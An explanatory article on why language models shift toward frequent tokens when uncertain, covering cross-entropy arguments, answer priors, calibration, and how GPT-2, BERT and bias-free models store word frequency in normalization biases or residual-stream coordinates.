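# How language models fall back on frequent tokens when uncertain, and what this means for hallucination

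## Word frequency, uncertainty and the last step of a language model

A language model is a program that takes text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. To write text, software picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

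The unigram distribution gives each token's share of a body of text, regardless of context. A few tokens make up most of the text. *Modeling the Unigram Distribution* (Nikkarinen, Pimentel and colleagues, 2021) cites the linguist George Zipf's 1935 observation that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency rank, so words like "the" and "of" dominate any corpus.

When the preceding text leaves the next token uncertain, a language model's probabilities tend to shift toward these common tokens. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the unigram distribution as what a model defaults to when its uncertainty is high. Researchers want to know which parts of the network produce this fallback, and whether it helps to explain hallucination, in which a model fluently states things that are false. The fallback is mostly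 what the training objective rewards, rather than a malfunction.

### From a vector to a list of probabilities

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. For each token position, a transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream, which has 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 model. The vector begins as an encoding of the current token. Each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it back. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and feed-forward blocks then process each position separately.

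A neuron is one unit in the hidden layer of a feed-forward block. It computes a single number, its activation, from the residual stream. The block then multiplies the neuron's output weights, a fixed vector, by the activation and adds the result to the residual stream. One can therefore study what makes a neuron active or what it adds.

Three operations turn the finished vector into probabilities:

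1. The final normalization rescales it. In GPT-2 this is LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Llama models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction.
2. The unembedding matrix converts the rescaled vector into one raw score per token, called a logit. In the smallest GPT-2 that means going from 768 numbers to 50,257.
3. The softmax turns each logit into a positive weight by exponentiating it, then divides by the sum of the weights so that the results add up to 1.

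A vocabulary of four tokens, "the", "of", "Paris" and "Lima", is enough to show how the last operation works. Suppose the text so far is "She was born in" and the logits are 0, 0, 2 and 4. Raising 2 to the power of each logit gives weights of 1, 1, 4 and 16. Dividing each weight by their sum, 22, gives probabilities of about 5%, 5%, 18% and 73%. Real models use the base e, about 2.718, instead of 2, which changes only the scale of the logits.

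Adding a fixed amount to a token's logit multiplies its unnormalized probability by a fixed factor. Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues (2022) use this in *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* to separate a model's output into two factors. If the last layer computes a contextual score for each token and adds a constant bias, the token's probability is proportional to a factor that depends on the context times one that is the same in every context. If each bias is the logarithm of the token's frequency, the constant factor is the unigram distribution, so a model can represent word frequency as a list of constants added to the logits.

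Researchers measure what a component contributes by ablating it, which means switching it off or fixing it at its average value, and then running the model again. Stolfo and colleagues fix neurons at their averages. If a neuron has activation n, average activation n̄ and output weights w, the final vector x becomes x + (n̄ − n)w, and the change in the prediction measures the neuron's effect. However, models often contain several neurons that do nearly the same job, and Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, point out that this redundancy complicates ablation studies. A neuron's measured effect may be small only because another component compensated for its ablation.

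### Why ignorance favours frequency

During training, a language model receives a penalty at each position equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. In base 2, the penalty is in bits, so it is 1 bit for a token given probability 1/2, 2 bits for 1/4 and 3 bits for 1/8. The average penalty is the cross-entropy loss.

Suppose now that the model gets no context at all, and that the four tokens make up 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 of the text. A model that predicts exactly these frequencies pays

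½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits

per token on average. A uniform guess, 1/4 for everything, costs 2 bits every time. Putting 97% on "the" and 1% on each of the others is far worse, at about 3.3 bits, because half of all tokens then carry a penalty of 6.6. Meister and colleagues put the point in terms of a person who does not know the language. The best single guess for the next word is the most frequent one, but the best set of probabilities is the list of frequencies.

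That no other prediction can beat 1.75 bits follows from a general identity. Write p for the true frequencies and q for the prediction. The cross-entropy is −Σ p log q. It splits into the entropy of p, −Σ p log p, and the KL divergence of q from p, Σ p log(p/q):

cross-entropy = entropy of p + KL(p‖q)

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one token is certain, 2 bits for a uniform choice among four tokens and about 15.6 bits for a uniform choice among 50,257. The entropy of p does not depend on the prediction, so a better prediction can reduce only the KL term. That term cannot be negative. Since ln x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, Σ p ln(q/p) is at most Σ (q − p), which is zero because both distributions sum to 1, and equality requires q = p for every token. The best prediction without context is therefore the unigram distribution, and the uniform guess has a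 higher loss by exactly its KL divergence, 0.25 bits.

Estimating the unigram distribution from raw counts gives zero probability to any word absent from the sample. Nikkarinen and colleagues found that 5.3% of the words in a million-word test set were missing from a training sample of 8 million words of Turkish Wikipedia. A fixed vocabulary of tokens removes most of this problem, and researchers who study language models generally count tokens in the training text.

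Before neural networks, engineers programmed the fallback by hand. An n-gram model estimates the next word from counts of what followed the last few words. *On the information rate of phones, syllables and words* (2026) uses a typical method. It subtracts a small discount from every count, passes the freed probability to a model with one word less of context, and repeats this down to plain unigram frequencies, with a uniform distribution for anything unseen. The share passed down is the discount times the number of different continuations seen, divided by how often the context occurred. With a discount of 0.75, a context seen 4 times with 3 different continuations passes down 56% of its probability, while one seen 400 times with the same 3 continuations passes down about half a percent. The model therefore relies on word frequency much more in unfamiliar contexts than in familiar ones.

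Neural networks behave similarly, although no such rule is built into them. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) define the "optimal constant solution" as the single prediction that minimizes average training loss when the input is ignored. Under cross-entropy, as argued above, this is the frequency of each label in the training data. They trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on inputs progressively less like the training data, such as rotated digits and noisy photographs. As the inputs became less familiar, the KL divergence between the networks' predictions and the constant solution shrank.

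They also traced a mechanism in small image classifiers. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the output was determined mostly by the network's built-in constants, which closely approximated the label frequencies. Adversarial inputs, which are designed to fool a network, did not follow this pattern. Only one of the datasets, a set of Amazon reviews, was text, and the labels were few. The result makes the fallback in language models unsurprising, but the mechanism may not carry over unchanged, because a language model's final normalization rescales a weak signal before it reaches the unembedding matrix.

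### The answer prior

The context is rarely of no use. Usually it determines what kind of thing comes next, but not which one. For example, when "was born in" follows a name that was not in the training data, the context indicates a place but not which place. The loss argument still applies, but to a smaller set of text, the positions that the model cannot distinguish from one another. The prediction that minimizes the loss over these positions gives each token a probability equal to its frequency among them. For an unknown person's birthplace, this is how often each place appears as a birthplace, and the overall frequency of "the" does not affect it. This second distribution is the answer prior.

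The four-token example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose three quarters of the people the model cannot identify were born in Paris and a quarter in Lima. Predicting the unigram distribution gives an average loss of 3 bits, since each city has a probability of 1/8. Restricting that distribution to the two cities gives each a probability of 1/2 and reduces the loss to 1 bit. Predicting the answer prior, 3/4 and 1/4, reduces it to 0.81 bits. The answer prior differs even from the unigram distribution with the impossible tokens removed, because text can mention a city often for its football club or stock exchange even if few people come from there.

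Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested whether a language model learns a prediction of this kind. They call it an intelligent "blind guess", meaning the one response distribution that minimizes the loss over all the training questions the model cannot answer. They trained Llama 2 7B, Meta's open 7-billion-parameter model, further on multiple-choice questions with answers A to D. In one version the correct letters were evenly spread. In another, the letters for unfamiliar questions were half B and half C, while those for familiar questions stayed evenly spread. On familiar test questions both models favoured the right letter. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached an even spread and the second's approached half B, half C. The four letters are equally familiar tokens,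 and the two versions differed only in the distribution of answers to unfamiliar questions.

The same group repeated the test with trivia questions, labelling the unfamiliar ones "I don't know". The model gave that reply more often as questions became less familiar. A control model was trained on the same number of "I don't know" labels, assigned to questions at random, and its use of the phrase did not vary with familiarity. The overall frequency of the response in the training data therefore did not explain this pattern.

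A model's blind guess also depends on the training objective. In a reinforcement learning version, a right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a random choice among four letters averaged −1.75. Models guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, but abstained when there was no penalty for it. These experiments concern short answers in one small model after further training, so they leave open how far ordinary pretraining on web text produces equally clean answer priors. They do show that any claim that a model falls back on frequent answers needs to specify where those answers are frequent.

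### Calibration, averages and top choices

A forecaster is calibrated when stated probabilities match outcomes. For example, it should rain on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. The same test applies to each token a language model predicts. If the model is calibrated, "Paris" comes next in 30% of the positions where the model gives it a probability of 0.3.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why training pushes models toward calibration. If a model is right only 60% of the time when it gives its top answer a probability of 70%, lowering that probability to 60% in every such case would reduce the loss, by about 0.03 bits per question for a yes-or-no outcome. A correction this simple is easy to learn, so a model trained at length on cross-entropy should already have made it. The paper proves that a model is calibrated exactly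 when no such correction is left to make. That training finds every easy correction is still an assumption, supported by partial proofs.

Their experiments were consistent with this. They sampled many answers to each question from models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and grouped the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one. Base models, which have had only pretraining, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Instruction-tuned models, and models that reasoned step by step before answering, were not reliably well calibrated.

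A calibrated model's predictions, averaged over real contexts, reproduce the unigram distribution. For example, "the" is the actual next token at 10% of the positions where the model gives it a probability of 10%, at 50% of the positions where the model gives it 50%, and so on. Averaging over these groups of positions, weighted by size, shows that the model's average probability for "the" equals the actual frequency of "the". This follows from the law of total probability and holds for every token.

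In the four-token example, suppose the correct prediction is (3/4, 1/4, 0, 0) in half of all contexts and (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4) in the other half. The average is (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8), which equals the unigram distribution, although neither prediction does. The argument requires calibration for every token. Many studies check calibration only for the model's top choice, and that weaker property does not guarantee the result.

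Hopton, Re and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Estimation of Unigram Surprisal in Computational Psycholinguistics*, use the same law to estimate the unigram distribution implied by a model. They sample text from the model and average its predicted probabilities over all positions. With 500 sampled texts, these estimates had about a thirteenth of the variance of estimates from counting the sampled words. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar average over 1,000 sequences of 30 tokens.

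Real models come close to the predicted match. According to *Language Model Evaluation Beyond Perplexity* (2021), text sampled from language models generally reproduces the unigram distribution quite well. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) reports the same for translation systems, except for extremely rare words.

A preference for common tokens is therefore not in itself an error. Common tokens should receive high probability on average, and when the context gives no information about the next token, their probability should equal their frequency. A model makes an error when it gives a token more probability than the token's actual frequency in contexts of that kind. Matching the unigram distribution is also weak evidence that a model is good, because a model that output this distribution at every position would be perfectly calibrated but useless.

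Even when a model's probabilities are correct, its text can contain too many common tokens if the software always picks the most probable one. With no context, the correct probability of "the" is 50%, but this rule writes it every time. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a continuation that is correct in 45% of contexts of some kind. It should be written 45% of the time, so always writing it over-represents it. The translation study found this effect in practice. Its systems matched word frequencies when the software sampled from the probabilities, but they overused frequent words and underused rarer ones under beam search, which looks for a high-probability sentence. Anyone who counts common words in a model's output therefore needs to know how the software chose them.

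### Two ways to be less confident

In the "She was born in" example, the logits 0, 0, 2 and 4 give Lima a probability of 73%. Two quite different changes would make this prediction less confident.

One way is to flatten the distribution by dividing all the logits by the same number greater than 1, which brings them closer together and moves the probabilities toward uniform. Raising a language model's "temperature" setting does this. Halving the logits gives 0, 0, 1 and 2, so the weights become 1, 1, 2 and 4, and Lima's probability falls to 50%. The tokens stay in the same order however large the divisor is.

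The other is to shift it toward the unigram distribution by adding to each logit a multiple of the token's log frequency. In base 2 the log frequencies are −1, −2, −3 and −3. Adding 3 to each gives the simpler list 2, 1, 0, 0 and doesn't change the softmax output. Adding twice this list to the logits makes them 4, 2, 2 and 4. The weights are then 16, 4, 4 and 16, so "the" now has the same probability as Lima, 40%.

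| Prediction | the | of | Paris | Lima | Entropy (bits) | KL divergence from unigram (bits) | Cost if an unknown birthplace follows (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5% | 5% | 18% | 73% | 1.19 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| Flattened | 12.5% | 12.5% | 25% | 50% | 1.75 | 0.88 | 1.75 |
| Shifted | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 1.72 | 0.32 | 2.82 |
| Uniform | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 2.00 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
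| Unigram | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 1.75 | 0 | 3.00 |

The flattened and shifted predictions have almost the same entropy, so measuring confidence alone cannot distinguish them. KL divergence separates them better, but flattening also cut it by more than half, because a very confident prediction is far from nearly every other distribution. A fall in KL divergence is therefore weak evidence of a shift without checking that the common tokens gained more than flattening would give them. Shifting can also overshoot. A third dose of the shift would put "the" at 70% and a fourth at 88%, when its true share is 50%.

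Shifting a prediction toward the unigram distribution works better than flattening it when the context carries no information, but worse when only a single fact is missing. In the first case, the shifted prediction has a loss of 2.07 bits per token and the flattened one 2.63. In the second, if the context guarantees a birthplace and only the person is unknown, with Paris correct three times in four, flattening lowers the loss from 1.96 bits to 1.75. Shifting raises it to 2.82 because it moves probability to "the" and "of", which cannot be right.

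*Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues, 2017) includes an early comparison of two kinds of label smoothing, a training method that discourages overconfidence. Label smoothing reserves a small share of the target probability for tokens other than the correct one and spreads it over the vocabulary, either evenly or by frequency. On a standard language modelling test, even smoothing reached a perplexity of 76.6 and frequency-based smoothing 76.3. (Perplexity is the loss converted into an equivalent number of equally likely choices, so lower is better.) On the validation data, even smoothing did slightly better, with 78.9 against 79.1. In English-to-German translation, even smoothing scored 23.52 and frequency-based smoothing 23.57 on the BLEU scale, where higher is better. These differences are too small to favour either method.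 Both were also applied at every position, whether or not the model was confident, so the experiment could not show which works better when the model is uncertain.

Two kinds of neuron in trained networks are candidates for carrying out these two operations. Entropy neurons flatten the next-token distribution, which Gurnee and colleagues liken to raising the temperature. Token frequency neurons shift the distribution by raising or lowering each token's logit in proportion to its log frequency.

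### Two meanings of "unigram neuron"

Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models trained from five different random starting points and looked for neurons that became active on the same inputs in each. They called the most common kind "unigram neurons". Each is active approximately if and only if the current input token is a particular word or part of a word, and most are in the first two layers. "Unigram" here means a single token, as opposed to a sequence of two or three. It does not refer to token frequency, although the name sounds like it describes a neuron that pushes the output toward the unigram distribution.

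*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) describes similar units in Meta's OPT models and calls them token-detecting neurons. To qualify, a neuron must be active at least 95% of the time when one of at most five tokens is present, and those tokens must account for at least 95% of its activity. The tokens are usually variants of one word, such as "weather" with and without a capital letter. The largest model, with 66 billion parameters, has 5,351 of these neurons, which together cover more than 10,000 tokens across all layers.

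In over 80% of cases, what these neurons add to the residual stream points away from the token they detect, so a neuron that responds to "school" lowers the score of "school". Voita and colleagues think this removes the current token's identity from the residual stream, which starts out encoding that token and has to end up encoding the next one.

Such a neuron responds to one word and acts on that word and a few likely successors, so it can suppress a common token without playing any part in a fallback on frequency. A token frequency neuron is named for its effect on the output, and it acts on the whole vocabulary at once. From here on, "token-detecting neuron" means a neuron that responds to a particular input token, including those that Gurnee's group called unigram neurons, and "token frequency neuron" means one that moves the output toward or away from the unigram distribution.

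## Stored word frequency in the output layers of BERT and GPT-2

An output bias, which adds a constant to each token's logit in the last layer, is the obvious place for a model to store word frequencies. GPT-2 has no output bias, but its average predictions still match word frequencies closely. In the smallest GPT-2 model, most of this frequency information comes from a bias inside the final normalization. In a similar model with no biases at all, it comes from a few coordinates of the residual stream.

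### The bias in the final normalization

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, studied the last step of GPT-2 and of BERT, a model that Google released in 2018 and that fills in blanked-out words instead of continuing a text. After rescaling the vector, GPT-2's LayerNorm also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned constant:

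LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − m)/s + b

Here x is the finished residual stream vector, m and s are the mean and standard deviation of its entries, γ holds the gains and b is the bias. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. Each token t has its own vector w_t in the unembedding matrix, and its logit is the inner product of w_t with LN(x):

logit of t = w_t · [γ ⊙ (x − m)/s] + w_t · b

Only the first term depends on the text. The second is a fixed number for each token, which *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) uses to gauge how readily GPT-2 produces that token whatever the prompt. Training can't set these numbers freely, because in GPT-2 small all 50,257 of them are computed from the 768 entries of b and the token vectors, which the model also uses for other purposes.

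Kobayashi's group ran the models on 5,000 sequences from OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, and averaged the predicted probabilities over all positions. For a calibrated model this average should be close to the unigram distribution. They then removed b and repeated the measurement.

| Model | KL divergence from corpus frequencies, with b | Without b | Rank correlation of w_t · b with token frequency |
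|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| BERT base | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.84 |
| BERT large | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.74 |

In GPT-2 small, removing 768 numbers made the divergence nearly six times as large. Common tokens became less probable and rare ones more probable, and the average prediction moved toward uniform. The same removal made little difference in GPT-2 XL, which has about 1.6 billion parameters.

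BERT does have an output bias with one constant per token, so training could have stored the frequencies there. But removing it from BERT base raised the divergence only from 0.20 to 0.23, a much smaller effect than removing the normalization bias had. Meister and colleagues found clearer evidence that training may not use an output bias to store word frequency. In their translation models, a bias that started at zero stayed close to zero throughout training, and one that started at the log frequencies stayed close to those.

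Models usually give higher probability to correct tokens that are common. In the translation models whose bias was initialized with log frequencies, this trend appeared to reverse when the bias was left out, which suggests that the other parameters had specialized in things other than frequency. With this initialization, translation quality was equal or better on five of six datasets.

### Frequency as a direction

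The inner product w_t · b measures how far a token's vector extends along the bias. The correlation of 0.78 in GPT-2 small therefore means that the unembedding matrix arranges tokens roughly by frequency along the direction of the bias. In BERT base, the normalization added its bias to vectors that were almost perpendicular to that bias, with an average absolute cosine of 0.08, compared with about 0.03 for unrelated directions in 768 dimensions. So very little of the frequency signal in that model was present before the normalization added the bias.

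Kobayashi's group also trained GPT-2 small further on abstracts of machine learning papers, whose word frequencies differ from those of general web text. Afterward, w_t · b correlated more strongly with word frequencies in the abstracts (the rank correlation rose from 0.38 to 0.62) and slightly less strongly with those in the original corpus (it fell from 0.78 to 0.73). Since this inner product depends on both the bias and the token vectors, it isn't clear from the correlations which of the two changed.

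Frequency also affects the length of token vectors, but less simply, so length alone is a poor guide to frequency. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) plots vector length against frequency for OLMo-1B after 10,000 training steps. In the unembedding matrix, length rises with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then falls. In the separate input embedding matrix, lengths had barely changed from their starting values, so at this stage the pattern came from learning to predict tokens, not from reading them. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* reports that in GPT-2, by contrast, tokens the model is less likely to produce tend to have longer vectors.

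### Turning the bias down

If the bias favours common words, weakening it should make a model's text more varied. Kobayashi's group multiplied b by a factor between 0 and 1 while GPT-2 continued ten-word openings from real texts. They measured diversity as the share of distinct words and phrases, averaged over lengths of one to four words. They measured quality with MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely a set of generated texts resembles human writing. They also computed perplexity on human text.

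| Model | Factor on b | Diversity | MAUVE | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 19.4 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.6 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 24.1 |
| GPT-2 small | 0 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 65.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 11.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 11.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0 | 0.53 | 0.86 | 12.1 |

GPT-2 small became more diverse at 0.6, but its text degenerated into proper nouns, repetition and ungrammatical strings. GPT-2 XL had a narrow range in which diversity and MAUVE both improved slightly. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that larger models predict rare words accurately enough that making those words more likely doesn't ruin the text. A simpler explanation is that the bias has little effect in GPT-2 XL, so changing it does little harm.

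The improvement also depended on the sampling method. The figures above come from top-p sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to 90%. With plain sampling from the full distribution, weakening the bias gave worse results at every model size, and halving b lowered GPT-2 XL's MAUVE score from 0.82 to 0.61. This makes sense if the original probabilities were about right. A weaker bias gives back some of the probability that rare tokens lose when top-p sampling cuts them off, but plain sampling has no such loss to correct.

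The same paper compares removing the bias to logit adjustment, a technique for classifiers whose labels are very uneven. Suppose 99 of every 100 photographs show a cat and one shows a lynx. A classifier that always answers "cat" is right 99% of the time, but its average accuracy over the two labels is only 50%. Logit adjustment aims at the second figure. During training it adds the log of each label's frequency to that label's logit, and afterwards it leaves this term out. What remains is the log of

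P(label given the photograph) / P(label)

up to a constant. If a photograph makes a lynx 20% likely, the ratio is 0.20/0.01 = 20 for the lynx and 0.80/0.99 ≈ 0.8 for the cat, so the adjusted classifier answers "lynx".

In GPT-2 small, the learned bias resembles the added log frequencies, and removing it resembles leaving them out. Kobayashi's group suggests that language models implicitly learn something like this balanced objective. That seems too strong, because GPT-2 trains on ordinary cross-entropy with the bias in place and keeps it when making predictions, which logit adjustment avoids. The comparison also holds only where the bias contains most of the frequency information, which is not the case in the larger models.

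### Why the bias matters less in larger models

Kobayashi's group leaves open why the effect shrinks as models get larger. Because the bias comes after every layer, no later component can compensate for its removal, so its own contribution to the match with word frequencies must be small in GPT-2 XL. The bias still orders tokens roughly by frequency there, with a rank correlation of 0.70, higher than the 0.43 in GPT-2 medium, where removing it did more damage. This is consistent with a small contribution because rank correlation ignores scale. Constants of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 order three tokens just as well as 1, 2 and 3, but barely change their probabilities.

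Larger models also arrange tokens by frequency. Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings*, used linear regression to predict the log of each token's average probability from its vector in the unembedding matrix. The regression explained 89.2% of the variation in GPT-2 small, 89.3% in GPT-2 XL, and 85.6% and 88.2% in Pythia 2.8B and GPT-J, two open models from the research group EleutherAI. It explained about 0.1% or less of the variation in a random target, so the number of coordinates, which runs to hundreds, does not account for the fit. *GPT2 is unigram-ist* (2024) searched for a single final vector that makes the unembedding matrix output the unigram distribution. The best vectors came within a KL divergence of 0.07 in a small GPT-2 model and 0.08 in a medium one, compared with 11.4 and 7.8 before training, but they systematically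 gave the rarest tokens too much probability.

Cho's group also derived why such a direction should exist. Write h for the vector that reaches the unembedding matrix. The log probability of token t is w_t · h minus a term that is the same for every token. Averaging over many texts gives

log(average probability of t) ≈ w_t · (average h) − constant

so tokens should line up by log frequency along the average final vector. The approximation replaces the log of an average with the average of a log, which works badly for tokens whose probability varies a lot. For a token with a probability of 10% in one context and 0.1% in another, the true average is about 5%, but averaging the logs gives 1%. The regression did not assume that the average vector is the right direction. It is therefore better evidence that a frequency direction exists than that the derivation has identified it.

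The formula does help with GPT-2 XL. In GPT-2, the average final vector is the bias plus the average of the text-dependent part, and either can carry the frequency signal. Since GPT-2 XL's average predictions still match word frequencies without the bias, most of the signal must come from the text-dependent part. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025) reports a possible form of this in models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, where a few very large last-layer coordinates favour common tokens. Larger networks may rely more on the text-dependent part because they can adjust it to each input. However, nobody has tested this on the GPT-2 models, and four models from one family are weak evidence of a trend.

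To check that the direction affects output, Cho's group edited token vectors along it. They picked ten tokens at random and tried to raise or lower each one's average probability by factors of up to 20. The result typically missed the intended change by a factor of about 1.2 in GPT-2 small, 1.4 in GPT-J and 1.9 in GPT-2 XL. The edits worked, but they were less precise in GPT-2 XL than in GPT-2 small, even though the regression had fitted both models equally well.

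### How a coordinate comes to hold the unigram distribution

A machine learning writer who goes by larry-dial studied how a network without biases stores word frequency. The model is about the size of GPT-2 small, with 11 layers and a residual stream of 768 numbers. Its linear layers and output have no biases, and its final normalization only rescales the vector to a length of √768, about 27.7. Over 600 training steps, the loss fell from 10.8 to 3.6 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). By then, the model represented the unigram distribution mainly in coordinate 275 of the residual stream, with smaller contributions from coordinates 360 and 573.

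Nothing in a transformer's design makes coordinate 275 special, so larry-dial used toy models to see how one coordinate could come to dominate. Each toy model predicts a digit from the digit before it. The logit is the product of an input coefficient and an output coefficient, summed over one or two coordinates. The digits have fixed frequencies, with 9 ten times as common as 0, and in most versions the previous digit carries no information about the next.

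With one coordinate, the input coefficients became constant and the output coefficients learned the frequencies. With two coordinates, the frequencies spread over both. But when one coordinate's input coefficients started at 10 instead of near zero, that coordinate learned all the frequencies and the other's output coefficients stayed at zero. In another version, where a 9 always followed a 3, the coordinate that started at 10 still learned most of the general pattern, while the other contributed more to the exception.

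In the language model, the head start came from one random number and grew through a feedback loop:

1. Before training, each token's input vector is random. The most extreme entry for "the" was −3.72, in coordinate 275. Since "the" makes up 3.36% of the training text, this entry alone moved the coordinate's average over the text by about −0.12. The average was −0.22, one of the most lopsided of all 768.
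2. The unembedding matrix and the output of every layer start at zero, so at the first step only the unembedding matrix receives a training signal. Whenever a token follows "the", training moves that token's output vector toward the input vector of "the", and so downward in coordinate 275. It moves the other tokens upward. About 9,000 of the 50,000 tokens went down, but they were mostly common ones. The plain average over the vocabulary was +0.005, while the average weighted by frequency was −0.0035.
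3. At the second step, the neurons in the feed-forward blocks start to learn. Training moves their output weights toward the vectors of the tokens that actually came next, which are mostly common tokens, so the weights became slightly negative in coordinate 275. Each input activates about half of the model's 33,792 neurons. Their small contributions added up and pushed 98% of positions further negative.
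4. Almost every position now had a negative value in coordinate 275, not just those containing "the". The unembedding matrix adjusted to this, the neurons adjusted to the unembedding matrix, and the cycle repeated.

The loop settles on frequencies because of how training changes the unembedding matrix. If a coordinate has the same value a at every position, the average gradient on token t's weight in that coordinate is

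a × (average predicted probability of t − actual frequency of t)

and this is zero only when the two agree. In a coordinate that is positive about as often as it is negative, most of these pushes cancel. A coordinate with a consistent sign therefore learns whatever is true of all contexts, and the unigram distribution is the simplest such pattern. In coordinate 275, common tokens ended up with negative weights. A negative value times a negative weight is positive, so the more negative the coordinate, the higher the logits of common tokens.

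Changing the head start in the toy models tests its effect directly. In the language model, the evidence for the role of "the" comes from tracing averages through the first few steps of one run. Changing the value of −3.72 and training again would show whether a different coordinate takes over.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

larry-dial tested how well the model had stored the unigram distribution by searching for the vector that best predicts it through the unembedding matrix. A uniform prediction over the padded vocabulary of 50,304 entries has a loss of ln 50,304, or about 10.8. The lowest possible loss is the entropy of the unigram distribution, 7.66. The fitted vector reached a loss of 7.73, so its prediction has a KL divergence of 0.07 from the unigram distribution, compared with about 3.2 for the uniform prediction.

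That matches the 0.07 in *GPT2 is unigram-ist*, so models with biases can also have a close fit. Unusually, the vector is concentrated in three of its 768 coordinates, with about half of its magnitude in coordinate 275 (negative) and about a quarter each in 360 (negative) and 573 (positive). These three coordinates had by far the largest average values after 600 steps.

The three coordinates favour somewhat different tokens. Compared with 275, coordinate 360 favours capitalized tokens without a leading space, the kind that usually begin a document. The marker that opens each document also has its largest value in coordinate 360. Coordinate 573 favours tokens that continue a word, while 275 favours tokens that start a new word in the middle of a text. These are crude answer priors that depend on the kind of position, even when the model is very uncertain about the next token. The evidence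 for the three roles is mainly lists of the ten tokens that each coordinate favours over another, so the roles may be less distinct than these descriptions suggest.

### A fixed bias and a variable coordinate

GPT-2's bias adds the same constants to the logits for every input, so it raises the logit of "the" by the same amount after "The capital of France is" as after a string of gibberish. It can still affect the probabilities more after the gibberish, because a constant has a larger effect when the text-dependent logits are close together.

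A coordinate of the residual stream can change from one position to the next, and neurons can write to it. In larry-dial's interpretation, a neuron that responds to a particular fact can signal certainty by adding to coordinate 275, making it less negative, while a neuron that responds to ambiguous text can signal uncertainty by subtracting from it. This is why larry-dial calls the combined direction an "uncertainty vector".

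Writing to the frequency direction shifts the prediction toward common tokens and also shrinks the logit differences that the context produced. A bias added after the final normalization would not shrink them. The normalization always rescales the vector to a length of 27.7, so a larger component along the frequency direction leaves a smaller one for the rest of the vector. Suppose the part that favours particular tokens has a length of 10 before normalization. If nothing lies along the frequency direction, that part is rescaled to 27.7. If the neurons have written 10 units along the frequency direction, both parts are rescaled to 19.6. If they have written 20 units, the frequency part is rescaled to 24.8 and the other part to 12.4.

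The role of the neurons is the least tested part of the account. The only evidence for it is the output weights of a few neurons in the last feed-forward block, two of which push strongly along coordinate 275. The study did not ablate these neurons to test whether they make predictions more or less confident. It also covers only one small model and stops after 600 steps, when the loss was still 3.6, so longer training could spread the signal out or move it elsewhere.

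larry-dial attributes the direction partly to the missing output bias, because a bias would model the unigram distribution directly and leave less for the residual stream to learn. But a bias may not do this, since the output biases in BERT and the translation models stored little or no word frequency information by themselves. Training the same small model with and without an output bias would test the explanation directly.

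### Later models without biases

Most recent open models have neither of the biases discussed above. In *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) looked for the frequency signal in three of them, Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). The companies have not released the training data, so Wu's group estimated token frequencies from RedPajama, an open text collection. They then calculated the final vector whose logits come closest to the log frequencies and called it the "average" token.

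A vector like this can be calculated for any unembedding matrix, so its existence proves little. To find where it lies, Wu's group split the space of final vectors into perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly the unembedding matrix amplifies them. They deleted one direction at a time from the average token and measured how much the logits of the 100 most frequent tokens changed. Deleting the directions that the matrix amplifies most or least changed these logits the most. It had much less effect on the logits of rare or randomly chosen tokens.

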